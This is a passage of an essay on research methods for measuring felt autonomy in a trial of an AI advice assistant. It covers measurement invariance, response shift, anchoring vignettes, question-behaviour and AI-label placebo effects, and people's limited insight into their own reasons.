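| Items that rise | False gain in the average | Standardised effect | Approximate fall in the CFI at the scalar step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
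| 3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |

The false gain grows steadily as more items are affected, but the evidence of a problem peaks at two items and disappears at four. In simulations, *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007) similarly found that when the lack of invariance was uniform, the change in fit did not rise steadily with the share of affected items.

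When all four items rise equally, they pass every invariance test and the model attributes the whole 0.4 points to autonomy. A larger sample would not help. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain why in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of methods for finding items that work differently in different groups. If a researcher raises a group's average on the attribute by an amount *c* and lowers each item's intercept in that group by its loading times *c*, the model predicts the same answers. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the data whether a group is 0.4 points more autonomous or answers every item 0.4 points more generously.

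A milder version of the problem arises when scores rise on only the two choice items. The test shows that the two pairs of items changed differently, but not which pair is biased. The assistant may have inflated scores on the choice items by 0.4 without changing autonomy, or it may equally have raised autonomy by 0.4 while biasing scores on the other two items downward by the same amount. Either explanation leaves two sound items, the proposed minimum for partial invariance, so the researcher could report no effect or a standardised effect of about 0.5 from the same data.

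Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, three of which work the same way in both groups. If a researcher wrongly uses one of the other two as the fixed point of comparison, the three sound items will look faulty and one group's average will appear to have risen by 0.8. Researchers can instead assume that most items are sound and choose the solution with the smallest total of item differences, which gives the correct answer in this example. But if two of four items are inflated, every solution from no gain to a gain of 0.4 has the same total, and if three are inflated, the method would identify the only sound item as faulty. Cheung warns that one common automated procedure can identify different faulty items depending on the order in which the researcher relaxes the restrictions, and that another, called alignment, is reliable only when no more than a quarter of the items are affected.

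So the researcher has to decide from the meaning of the items, which people can reasonably disagree about. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on a checklist for analysing questionnaires, argues that invariance is neither sufficient nor necessary for valid measurement. It is not sufficient because the tests miss any influence that affects all items alike, as in the last row of the table. The comment argues that it is not necessary either, because items may legitimately work differently in different groups. A defender of the assistant could similarly argue that a person who can see her options laid out is better placed to choose, so the higher answers to the choice items reflect a real improvement in one part of autonomy. Whether the 0.4 points are an error then depends on whether the researcher meant to measure how many options people had or how many they were aware of. She should settle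 this when she writes the items, before she knows which answer favours the product.

### Why random assignment does not solve the problem

Randomisation makes the two groups alike only at the start. *Measurement Induced Confounding (2026)* explains that this likeness extends to attributes nobody can observe directly, so both groups will have about the same number of naturally generous raters. But the false gain in the example arises after assignment, from using the assistant.

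Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, therefore list two separate assumptions for such experiments: that the researcher assigned people at random, and that the treatment does not affect the errors in measuring the outcome. They compare violating the second assumption to recording distances in miles for the control group and in kilometres for the treatment group. The difference between the averages would be misleading however carefully the researcher had randomised.

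*Measurement Invariance Testing Works (2024)* reports experiments in which an intervention appears to have changed how people read the questions. In two of them, the intervention was meant to give people a "growth mindset", the belief that abilities can develop. The treatment and control groups met the standard for invariance before the intervention but not after it. Answers were comparable over time in the control group but not in the treatment group. Teaching people a new way to think about ability might well change how they read questions about ability. A month with an assistant that talks about "your options" and "your choice" could do the same for questions about autonomy.

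The same work includes a check on the tests themselves. Some participants answered questions about the meaning of life and others about the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. The invariance test clearly showed that the two groups were not answering about the same thing. In two other experiments, participants watched a video that taught the rules behind a type of puzzle, and they then scored higher on the puzzles than their measured intelligence would predict. These results support using the tests to detect changes that affect some items more than others, but they don't show that the tests would detect a change that affects every item equally.

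Fu and Green recommend measuring the outcome in several different ways, so that the measures are less likely to share the same errors. Four agree-or-disagree statements on one page do little to prevent this, because a more generous standard would raise the scores on all four. If the researcher also asks participants to list the options they considered, a change in their standard for the word "free" should have less effect on the length of the list.

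### What researchers have tested

*The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale* (Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund, 2021) tested a work version of the BPNSFS, the main questionnaire on psychological needs. The samples were 281 finance and sales employees, 299 dental hygienists and 459 municipal employees in Norway, and 393 English-speaking US workers recruited online. The study first compared the Norwegian samples with each other, and then all the Norwegians with the Americans. The table gives the CFI at each step.

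| Step | Between the Norwegian samples | Between Norwegian and English |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Metric | 0.937 | 0.951 |
| Scalar | 0.928 | 0.940, or 0.944 after freeing one intercept |
| Strict | 0.912, or 0.919 after freeing one error term | 0.933, or 0.936 after freeing one error term |

Olafsen and colleagues freed only items about competence and relatedness, so the autonomy items remained equal throughout. This supports comparing felt autonomy at work between Norwegian and American employees. However, the result depends on the cutoff. Every step lowered the CFI by more than 0.002, even after the adjustments, so none would have passed the stricter criterion that Meade and colleagues suggest.

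The CFI also summarises all 24 items, so it can hide a problem in a few of them. Suppose the two inflated choice items in the invented example belonged to a 24-item scale like this one, with six equally reliable parts that correlate at about 0.45. The 0.4-point rise that lowered the CFI by 0.07 with four items would lower it by slightly less than 0.01 with 24, and the scale would pass. A chi-square test with 250 people in each group would very probably still detect the problem. Researchers interested in autonomy should therefore also test the autonomy items separately.

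None of this shows whether the items work the same way with and without an AI assistant. The four samples differed in occupation, and one also differed in language and country, but Olafsen and colleagues did not group participants by AI use. A good translation shows that the Norwegian and English words mean much the same to people answering about their jobs, but an assistant could still change how people apply those words within either language.

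The advice trial would have to run its own invariance test, which psychologists seldom do. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2025), in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, examined 426 psychology articles with open data and found 929 comparisons of average scores between groups, experimental conditions or occasions. The original researchers had tested only 4% of these for invariance, and Maassen and colleagues could reproduce none of the reported tests. They then ran 174 tests themselves, on comparisons with enough data for adequate statistical power. Only 26% reached scalar invariance, and 58% failed completely. Some complete failures may be due to a badly designed scale that fits neither group, rather than to groups understanding the questions differently. But in nearly half of the comparisons that failed at the configural step, the number of attributes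 differed between the groups.

Studies that question people many times over days or weeks seem to have the same problem. In *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies*, researchers reported testing invariance for four of 26 attributes measured with several items. The most common reason they gave for not testing it was that they did not know how. Others said they did not know it mattered or thought it irrelevant to their type of study.

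For the advice trial, the researcher should test the items before anyone receives the assistant and again a month later. If the items fail both times, that suggests a poor scale or groups that differed by chance. If they pass the first time but fail the second, that suggests the assistant or the search engine changed how people answer.

### When people's standards change

The researcher may also want to know whether each group gained or lost autonomy over the month. Response shift can distort this comparison. It occurs when a person's answers change because her standards, priorities or understanding of the question have changed. Golembiewski and colleagues drew similar distinctions in research on organisations in 1976, and Sprangers and Schwartz described three forms of response shift in research on health and quality of life in 1999.

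*Recalibration* is a change in the standard a respondent uses to choose a number. The user in the earlier example recalibrated when they came to rate a choice from a ranked list of three options as 6 instead of 4.

*Reprioritisation* is a change in how much different parts of the attribute matter to the respondent. The nurse who used an assistant to think about leaving her hospital once judged her freedom at work mainly by how many free evenings she had. She now judges it mainly by her seniority, so she may rate her freedom higher in a job that leaves her fewer free evenings.

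*Reconceptualisation* is a change in what a respondent understands the attribute to be. For example, a man might at first take "deciding for myself" to mean working out his own reasons, and later take it to mean being the one who presses "accept".

Response shift can also lower scores. A user who has become more alert to steering may rate her freedom lower even though she is now harder to influence.

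Researchers can look for response shift by running the invariance steps across occasions instead of groups. Reconceptualisation should change which items belong together, reprioritisation should change the loadings, and recalibration should change the intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a method that also splits the observed change into true change and response shift. Like every invariance test, however, it cannot detect a response shift that affects all items equally. If a month with the assistant makes a user equally more generous on all the autonomy items, the method will treat the whole shift as true change. Recalibration could easily take that form, because somebody who expects less freedom has a reason to rate every statement about freedom higher.

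### Asking about the past and about other people

A retrospective pretest tries to avoid this by collecting both ratings at the end. The researcher asks the participant how free she feels now and how free she was a month ago, assuming that she applies one standard to both. Suppose a woman rated her freedom 4 before the trial and now rates it 6, but in retrospect also rates her earlier freedom 6. By her present standard nothing has changed, and the two-point difference between her two ratings of the earlier time is an estimate of recalibration.

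This estimate may be wrong because it depends on memory. People often reconstruct how they used to feel from how they feel now and what they believe must have happened in between. If the woman believes that AI empowers people, she may remember her earlier self as more constrained than she was and rate that self a 3. Her estimated gain would then be three points instead of two, and the correction would have increased the error.

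Because the researcher assigned people at random, the assistant users and the control group, who searched the web, should have had about the same average autonomy at the start. If the assistant users now rate their freedom at the start lower than the control group rates theirs, the month with the assistant must have affected their memory or their standards. The retrospective ratings can't show which, but a clear difference would be reason enough not to use them as a correction.

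Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom participants rate on the same scale they use for themselves. One might read: "Anna is thinking of moving to another city. An adviser tells her about two cities, and she picks one of them. How free was Anna's choice?" Anna's situation stays the same, so if a participant rates it 3 before the month and 5 after it, the participant's standard has probably become more lenient. If the participant's rating of her own freedom also rose from 4 to 6, she still rates herself one point above Anna.

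This can detect a shift in how people judge freedom that an invariance test misses. In the earlier case, all four items rise by 0.4 points while autonomy stays the same. If the assistant has made people more generous in judging freedom, they should also rate Anna about 0.4 points higher than the search group does. Subtracting this from the difference between the groups' self-ratings would leave about zero.

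The correction assumes that participants judge Anna by the same standard as themselves, and that both groups picture the same situation when they read the vignette. Participants may not apply the same standard if they regard their own shortlist as helpful and Anna's as restrictive. And if the vignette says that Anna's adviser was a chatbot, people who have used one for a month will imagine something different from people who have not. Making the adviser human would reduce this risk, but the vignette would then be less closely related to what the trial studies.

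Reconceptualisation is harder to correct because no single number can adjust for it. If a user comes to think that freedom means getting a good result quickly, she may give a higher rating than before to a character who accepts excellent advice without thinking, and a lower one to a character who spends a month weighing options. The researcher could write several vignettes that separately vary the number of options, the amount of pressure and the quality of the outcome, and see which of these matters more to participants after the month than before. She could also follow an item with an open question, such as "What were you thinking of when you answered?" Leitgöb and colleagues describe this as web probing, a way to check whether people in different groups understand an item the same way.

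### People who credit AI with gains in agency

It can be hard to tell a real gain from a changed standard, as *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Between April and July 2025, participants kept a video diary of notable experiences with AI and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. The researchers later interviewed twelve of them again.

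Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean people's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them, and they treat the feeling of agency as a general sense of capacity. This is broader than the sense of agency that experimenters measure with key presses. Participants most often reported that regular use of AI had increased their feeling of agency. They described getting tasks done, thinking more clearly, managing emotions and dealing better with other people. Fewer described being better able to navigate institutions such as the health system.

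Some of the accounts include events that an outsider could check. Charmaine, in Singapore, said that AI had improved how she communicated at work, that her colleagues had noticed, and that her pay had gone up. Liam, in the United States, fixed a door after a chatbot identified a part he could not name. Judging himself by a more generous standard could not have fixed the door. Charmaine's case also seems to involve more than a change in how she rates herself, although her pay might have risen without AI.

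Other accounts fit both readings. Rhonda, a business owner, felt that AI had taken her from fulfilling "60 percent" of her potential to more than 80. Her comparison is in effect a retrospective pretest with no original pretest to check it against. She may have become more capable, since she also credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. She may also have changed her idea of her potential, or remembered her earlier self as less capable because she believes that AI changed her life. She also felt that using AI was turning her into the person she needed and wanted to be. She may have come closer to what she always wanted, or her idea of what she wants may have changed.

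People whose lives were unpredictable, with little money or support, tended to report larger gains than people in stable circumstances. They may have benefited more from a patient adviser available at any hour. Or, being used to few options, they may have felt much freer after a change that a better-supported person would hardly notice. Isaac, a young man in Singapore who had long felt in control of his life, often used AI for narrow purposes and reported no gain. AI may have made no difference to him, or his sense of control may already have been so strong that it had little room to grow.

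Some participants thought they were gaining and losing agency at once. Travis valued AI's help with data analysis at work but was alarmed to find himself tempted to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. To answer a question about his agency in general, he would have to weigh the gain against the loss. He might weigh them differently after another year of use, and this reprioritisation alone could change his score.

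Beacock and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the gains are illusory, or that people gain confidence without gaining skills or material benefits. The study was not designed to settle this, as it had no comparison group and no measurements from before people began using AI. It also recruited only daily users, so it would have missed anyone who tried a chatbot, felt worse and gave it up. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the research, and several of the researchers work for Google. The researchers also interviewed four participants in each country together with a friend or relative, whose observations they could compare with the participant's own account. This method could help future studies, because a month of chatbot use by the participant is less likely to change the friend's or relative's standards than the participant's own.

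### Is a contented user mismeasured or changed?

Even a perfect record of how someone's standards shifted would leave a philosophical question. The woman described earlier rates a choice from a list of three as 6 out of 7, where she would once have given it 4. She may feel as steered as before but use the numbers differently, in which case the higher score is a measurement error under any theory of autonomy. Or she may have stopped feeling steered because she no longer expects more than three options. Her felt autonomy has then risen, and a questionnaire that records a rise is accurate.

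Anchoring vignettes cannot distinguish these cases, because she would rate Anna's choice between two cities higher in both. Subtracting the change in her rating of Anna corrects an error if only her use of the numbers has changed, but removes a real increase in felt autonomy if her feelings have changed.

Elster's fox is the standard example of an adaptive preference, a desire that has adjusted to fit the available options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster objects mainly to how such desires arise. He contrasts the fox, who came to want less without noticing, with someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. By that test, a user who chooses to see only three options because long lists exhaust her has not lost autonomy, even if her standards fall. But a user may have lost some if her assistant shortened the list without her noticing until three options seemed plenty.

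There are strong reasons not to treat this kind of contentment as a mistake. Nearly all desires adapt to circumstances, and often this is sensible. A man whose bad knee stops him walking in the hills may take up swimming and come to love it, and we wouldn't call his happiness a measurement error. A researcher who overrules a user's sincere verdict also replaces the user's view of a good life with her own, which seems inconsistent with respecting autonomy. This could also be unfair, because people with the fewest options would be the most likely to have their answers discounted.

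Still, the man with the bad knee knows what he gave up and why. The user with the shortened list may not know that there were other options, so we can infer little from her contentment about whether she would accept the arrangement if she understood it. A researcher can find out without overruling her by showing her the options the assistant left out, offering her the full list for a few weeks, and then asking how she wants to choose in future. If she goes back to the short list, she still prefers it after a fair comparison. If she keeps the full list and feels that she had been missing something, her earlier rating described her feelings correctly but depended on her not having seen the other options.

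After a year of relying on the assistant, a user may have lost the habit of comparing options and return to the short list because she finds the full one tiring. Her choice would be sincere, but it would partly reflect a skill she had lost through using the assistant. The results of this test would be easier to interpret if users were offered the full list early in the trial, before habits have formed.

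For the advice trial, the researcher should report the unadjusted ratings of felt autonomy alongside the vignette ratings. If both are higher in the assistant group, she can say that these users rated themselves freer and applied a more lenient standard. She should not call the result a gain in autonomy without evidence about which options the users had and which of those they saw.

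## How being studied changes the answers

The checks on people's standards all require more questions, such as autonomy items before the trial, vignettes about Anna, and a list of each participant's options and priorities. Answering these questions can change how participants use an assistant, or how they describe it afterwards.

Suppose the nurse who is thinking of leaving her hospital answers a survey question about whether she feels free to disagree with advice. That evening the assistant suggests a post in administration. She remembers the question, wonders whether she has been agreeing too easily, and asks for alternatives. This is an example of reactivity, a change in what people feel or do caused by measuring it.

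She might instead use the assistant as she normally would, but guess from the items that the study is about dependence on AI. She may then rate her autonomy low to help the researcher, or high to avoid looking gullible. Cues that let participants guess what a study expects are called demand characteristics.

An expectation effect can begin as soon as the researcher tells a participant she will be using AI. She may feel in command of her decision from the start if she thinks AI is brilliant, or take an ordinary suggestion as pressure if she thinks it is manipulative.

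With random assignment, the effects of being studied cancel out only if they are equal in both groups. They are unlikely to be equal, because people in the search group have no assistant to resist or depend on, and nobody has told them they are using AI.

### Questions that change behaviour

Most of the evidence on reactivity concerns the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about a behaviour changes whether they do it. In Sherman's original 1980 demonstration, 31% of people who had predicted whether they would do something socially desirable later reported doing it, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction.

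Later estimates are much smaller. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) combined 94 tests with 116,087 participants and found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations. The average was 0.08 after correcting for studies that probably went unpublished, and 0.07 in the 27 tests with a low risk of bias. The effect also faded with time. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) found a larger average of 0.24, but only for questions about people's intentions and predictions, which autonomy questionnaires rarely ask.

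Some of the larger figures come from counting only the people who completed the questions. In seven studies that allowed both calculations, the effect was 0.42 among those people and 0.08 among everyone assigned to receive the questions. Someone who fills in a form about giving blood is probably keener than average to give it. The analysis of the advice trial should therefore include everyone assigned, even people who skipped the questionnaire.

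Researchers disagree about why questions have this effect. A question may bring an existing attitude to mind, or it may make people uneasy about contradicting their answer. The nurse, having just written that she makes her own decisions, might feel uncomfortable accepting the next suggestion. Wood and colleagues found little support for either explanation. Wilding and colleagues favour the second, partly because of a bowel screening study in which 97.8% of people returned their screening kit after an ordinary questionnaire, compared with 94.3% after one that came with an incentive and 94.5% in a control group. People with an outside reason for answering may feel less bound by what they wrote. If so, questionnaires may affect paid participants in an AI trial less than volunteers.

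This evidence applies to autonomy only by analogy. The studies covered behaviours such as flossing, voting and giving blood, and none of them closely resembles resisting a suggestion in the middle of a conversation. Even among these behaviours, the average effect ranged from 0.61 for flossing to −0.15 for using condoms. The averages also measure how questions affect people in general, and an effect of 0.07 in both groups of the advice trial would not bias the comparison. The researcher needs to know whether questions affect assistant users more than they affect searchers, and the averages don't measure that difference.

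### Asking every day

A month-long trial might use the daily version of the need-satisfaction questionnaire, which gives participants many more chances to react to being questioned. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* describes how people could learn which items are coming, watch themselves between prompts, and change what they do in expectation of the next one. More prompts a day should therefore produce more reactivity. But in that study, people's clarity about their own emotions rose over time regardless of how often the researchers prompted them. A few prompts may be enough to cause the rise, or something else may have caused it. To find out which, researchers would need a group that receives no prompts.

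The length of a study may matter more. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* detected no reactivity (change caused by being measured) over one week, but cites studies lasting 14 days, 30 days and six weeks that did. Results also depend on which measure researchers use. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, suicidal thoughts showed no upward or downward trend across repeated prompts. Scores on a separate questionnaire were 0.30 standard deviations lower after the study than before, though they might have fallen without any prompts.

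*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* separates reactivity in behaviour and feeling from reactivity in reporting, where only the answers change. The second kind resembles the change of standards that long use of an assistant can cause, but the questionnaire causes it. For some items, the researcher can use a log to tell the two kinds of reactivity apart. If the nurse reports accepting fewer suggestions each week while her chat log shows a constant number, her reporting has changed. Willingness can't be checked this way because no log records it. The simplest protection is to give the daily questions to a random half of each group and compare the two halves at the end.

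### The Solomon four-group design

The same idea, applied to questions asked before a trial, is called the Solomon four-group design. The researcher randomly assigns people to the assistant or the search engine, and separately to a pretest or no pretest. Everyone answers the questionnaire at the end. Suppose the final averages on a seven-point autonomy scale are as follows (the figures are invented):

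| | With pretest | Without pretest |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Search engine | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Apparent effect of AI | −0.4 | −0.1 |

A conventional trial that questioned everyone beforehand would have reported a loss of 0.4 points. The Solomon design shows that 0.3 of those points come from the combination of the pretest with the assistant:

(4.6 − 5.0) − (4.9 − 5.0) = −0.3

The pretest had no effect by itself, since the two search groups have the same average. Ordinary users do not fill in an autonomy questionnaire before they open a chatbot, so −0.1 is the better estimate for them.

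We cannot tell from this design why the pretest mattered. Thinking about autonomy may have led users to notice real pressure from the assistant, so they felt less free and said so. They may instead have judged the same experience more strictly, or guessed the hypothesis and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If the chat logs show that pretested users also asked for more alternatives, that would suggest the pretest changed their behaviour as well as their ratings.

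Quantifying Health's *Solomon Four-Group Design*, an introductory guide, says that the design needs twice the sample of an ordinary two-group study, but detecting the interaction takes even more people. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a two-group trial needs about 350 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. A Solomon trial needs about 1,400 for the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size, because it compares two differences, each with its own sampling error. The advice trial, with 2,000 participants, is large enough for this, but many trials are not. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health*, a 2026 study of an exercise app, had final measurements from 107 people across the four groups. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations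 or larger.

Small samples are a particular problem because of how researchers usually analyse the design. *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*, a trial of a tool for deciding about vaccination, followed the common procedure of testing for an interaction and, if none is found, combining all four groups to estimate the treatment effect. If the invented trial had 100 people in each group, the interaction of −0.3 would have a p-value of about 0.13, so the researcher would conclude that the pretest did no harm and combine the groups. She would then report a statistically significant loss of 0.25 points (p ≈ 0.01), two and a half times the effect on people who had no pretest. She would do better to make the groups without a pretest the main comparison from the outset, and to publish the interaction with its confidence interval.

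Wilding and colleagues found eight tests with a Solomon design, in which the average effect of questions on behaviour was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.17). This suggests that questions alone don't have a large effect on average, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small one.

### Guessing what the study is about

Demand characteristics can create a difference as large as the one the trial is designed to detect. Suppose 30% of the assistant group guess that the study is about dependence and lower their ratings by one point to be helpful, but only 10% of the search group do. The assistant group's average falls by 0.3 points and the search group's by 0.1, so the assistant group shows a false loss of 0.2 points relative to the search group.

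Experimenters can't tell from the ratings whether this has happened, so they ask participants what they believed, and the timing of that question matters. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told people that an AI was adapting a task to their stress levels, although no AI existed. After revealing the deception, they asked 64 participants whether they had believed in the system. Only 27 said yes, while 27 said partially and 10 said no. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, used a similar deception but asked about it before revealing anything, and none of their 28 participants reported suspecting it. The two samples differed in other ways, but participants may well overstate their suspicions after learning of a deception, and may be too polite to accuse the experimenter before then.

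Participants can also doubt that the AI is real without guessing the hypothesis, or guess it without doubting the AI. Some evidence suggests that eagerness to please does not fully explain such effects. In *Placebo and nocebo interventions impact perceived but not actual proprioceptive accuracy*, 78 young people received sham electrical stimulation of the elbow that supposedly improved or worsened their sense of the joint's position. The stimulation changed how accurate they thought they were but not their actual accuracy, and their motivation to cooperate with the experiment made little difference. Autonomy ratings are probably more vulnerable to participants' motives, because many people would like to be seen as independent, while a question about one's elbow has no flattering answer.

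### Being told that it is AI

Several experiments have tested the effect of an AI label by itself, by telling people about AI support that did not exist.

| Experiment | People analysed | What the AI supposedly did | Expectation with and without "AI" | Performance with and without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | Chose word puzzles to suit the player's stress, seen through a webcam | 24.4 and 21.1 puzzles solved out of 40 | 61.2% and 60.8% solved |
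| Kloft and colleagues | 64 (58 for performance) | Adapted a letter-recognition task to stress | 142 and 130 correct out of 200 (average of estimates before and after the task) | 90.1% and 89.4% correct; 604 and 611 ms per answer |
| von Felten and colleagues | 28 (27 for errors) | Corrected and sped up a computer mouse | 5.6 and 3.6 on a seven-point scale | 8.2% and 9.0% errors |

The label raised expectations every time. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), people still thought they had done better with the AI after finishing the puzzles, although their scores were practically the same. Kloft and colleagues found slightly faster and more accurate answers, but the 7 ms gain was small compared with the 23 ms people gained through practice between the two halves of the session. Von Felten and colleagues detected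 no difference in errors, workload or usability, though their study was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects. In interviews, their participants still described the unaltered mouse as smoother and faster.

Demand effects may also have influenced the expectation ratings. Von Felten and colleagues described the supposed AI in technical language, had the supervisor read the description aloud, and then asked participants how they would perform "compared to the other configurations". This would have made it harder for participants to answer that the AI would make no difference.

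Careful wording may not remove participants' expectation that AI will help them. Kloft and colleagues told about half of their participants that the system had lowered performance and raised stress in earlier users, but these participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, participants who had to show they understood this warning no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and better overall.

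None of these experiments measured autonomy, but two others come closer because they measured the sense of agency. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a review, describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which participants pressed a touchpad to cause a tone, alongside a partner who could supposedly cause it too. In fact, the participant always caused it. When the partner was a computer, participants showed no intentional binding, even on trials where they were convinced they had produced the tone themselves. This suggests that a machine's presence can change a measure of agency without changing anyone's control, although binding may not measure agency at all.

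The other experiment used a brain-machine interface that moves a virtual hand in response to brain signals. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* compared real control with a sham version in which participants only believed they were moving the hand. Ratings of agency averaged 5.57 with real control and 5.75 with the sham, a difference well within what chance could produce. People who expect to be in control may therefore report control they do not have. Their ratings did respond to events, though, since in 17 of the 30 participants they fell as the delay before the hand moved grew longer.

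The "AI" label could make a conversation seem better or worse. Scientific American reports a study in which everyone used the same chatbot, but people who expected it to be caring described a better experience than people who expected it to have bad intentions. von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller, closer to the advice trial, in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. If the same held for personal advice, the label could change ratings of autonomy without changing people's decisions.

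If the question is what happens when people adopt the product as sold, users' expectations are part of its effect, because real users also know they are talking to an AI. But a researcher who wants to attribute the result to something the assistant does, such as offering few options, has to separate out those expectations, because changing the design would leave the effect of the AI label in place. Expectations may also fade as people get used to a product, in which case a one-month result would be a poor guide to the second year.

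### Other remedies and what they cost

The researcher could add a sham-AI condition to separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the assistant itself. This is easy with word puzzles, where the sham can do nothing, but a sham adviser has to give advice. Experienced counsellors could write the replies, and the researcher could falsely tell half of the clients that an AI wrote them. Comparing the two halves would isolate the label's effect. However, the counsellors would need to match a chatbot's speed and tone, and the deception is hard to justify when someone may resign from her job before learning the truth. A milder version gives everyone the same real assistant and tells a random half that it has a special module for understanding their values. This tests only the effect of the extra claim, because everyone still knows that the adviser is an AI.

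Asking about autonomy only at the end avoids reactivity to a pretest and requires no extra work. But the researcher then can't measure change or check whether the items worked the same way in both groups at the start, and the results are less precise. If scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.6, a trial without the earlier scores needs about 56% more participants for the same precision. The researcher also lacks the nurse's initial list of options and priorities, which would show whether the assistant changed what the nurse wanted. Writing such a list probably affects people more than rating any statement, because it is a sensible way to prepare for advice. Collecting it from a random half of participants, as in a Solomon design, would preserve some of the information and show how writing the list affected them.

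Hiding eight autonomy items among forty about sleep, work and reading habits makes the purpose harder to guess. But the longer questionnaire encourages careless answers, and alert participants will still notice how often the word "choice" comes up. The consent form must also be vague about the purpose, so the researcher should explain it afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

Delaying a questionnaire allows time for the effect of an earlier one to wear off. But during the delay people forget the conversation, some drop out, and those who remain learn how the decision turned out, which affects their ratings of control. A delay also doesn't reduce demand effects if the final questionnaire itself reveals the hypothesis.

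Before revealing anything, the researcher can ask participants what they thought the study was about, starting with an open question. *Sham tDCS controls*, a 2026 guide to experiments with sham brain stimulation, also recommends neutral, standardised instructions and suggests recording which treatment people believe they received and how confident they are. In the advice trial everyone knows which tool they have, so their guesses about the hypothesis are more useful than their guesses about the treatment. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis, including those who guessed correctly, and to report separately how the guesses differed between the groups. A participant may have thought of dependence because the assistant kept steering her, and excluding her would remove evidence of harm.

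Finally, the researcher can record behaviour in the background. Participants agree at the start to let her see their conversations, and she doesn't interrupt them with questions that would prompt them to reflect in the middle of a decision. But they still know they are being recorded, so someone discussing whether to leave her partner may hold back or refuse to take part, and refusals would make the sample less typical. The researcher can see from the log that the nurse asked for no alternatives before accepting the post in administration, but not whether the nurse accepted it willingly.

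## Influence that users do not notice

Participants who don't know what a study is about and answer every question honestly can still be wrong about why they made a decision. Suppose an AI assistant brings up hospital administration in every conversation with a nurse, who later takes an administrative job and says the assistant's comments had no effect on her decision. She may sincerely believe this and be mistaken. People usually know what they currently think and want, but they often don't know what led them to it. Many questionnaire items about autonomy cover both at once.

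### What people know about their own reasons

The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which distinguishes three things a person may miss: what affected her, the change in her response, and the connection between the two. The nurse might remember every message about administration, and even that she used to want to stay on the wards, without connecting the messages to her change of mind.

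In one demonstration, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In another demonstration, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were then asked in a word association task to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, students said things like "My mother uses Tide".

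People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns, and removed a description of her messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their judgements from what seems plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than observing them. On this theory, a user may correctly report that a blunt warning from an assistant changed her mind, but miss the effect of the order in which the assistant listed her options.

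Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and that several of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one experiment found that participants had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Another problem is that the experiments compared groups, so they can't show which students were influenced. If learning the word pairs raised the share of "Tide" answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and those students were right to deny any influence.

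### Choice blindness

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could catch individuals in an error. An experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. He then handed them the photograph they had chosen, except on three trials, when he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected. For some pairs, he asked them to explain their choice while they had the photograph.

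Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and at most 26% when counting everything they reported in interviews afterwards, including uncertain cases. They explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones, and some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had turned down. Of those who noticed no swaps, 84% believed they would have noticed one. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls this effect choice blindness and presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research.

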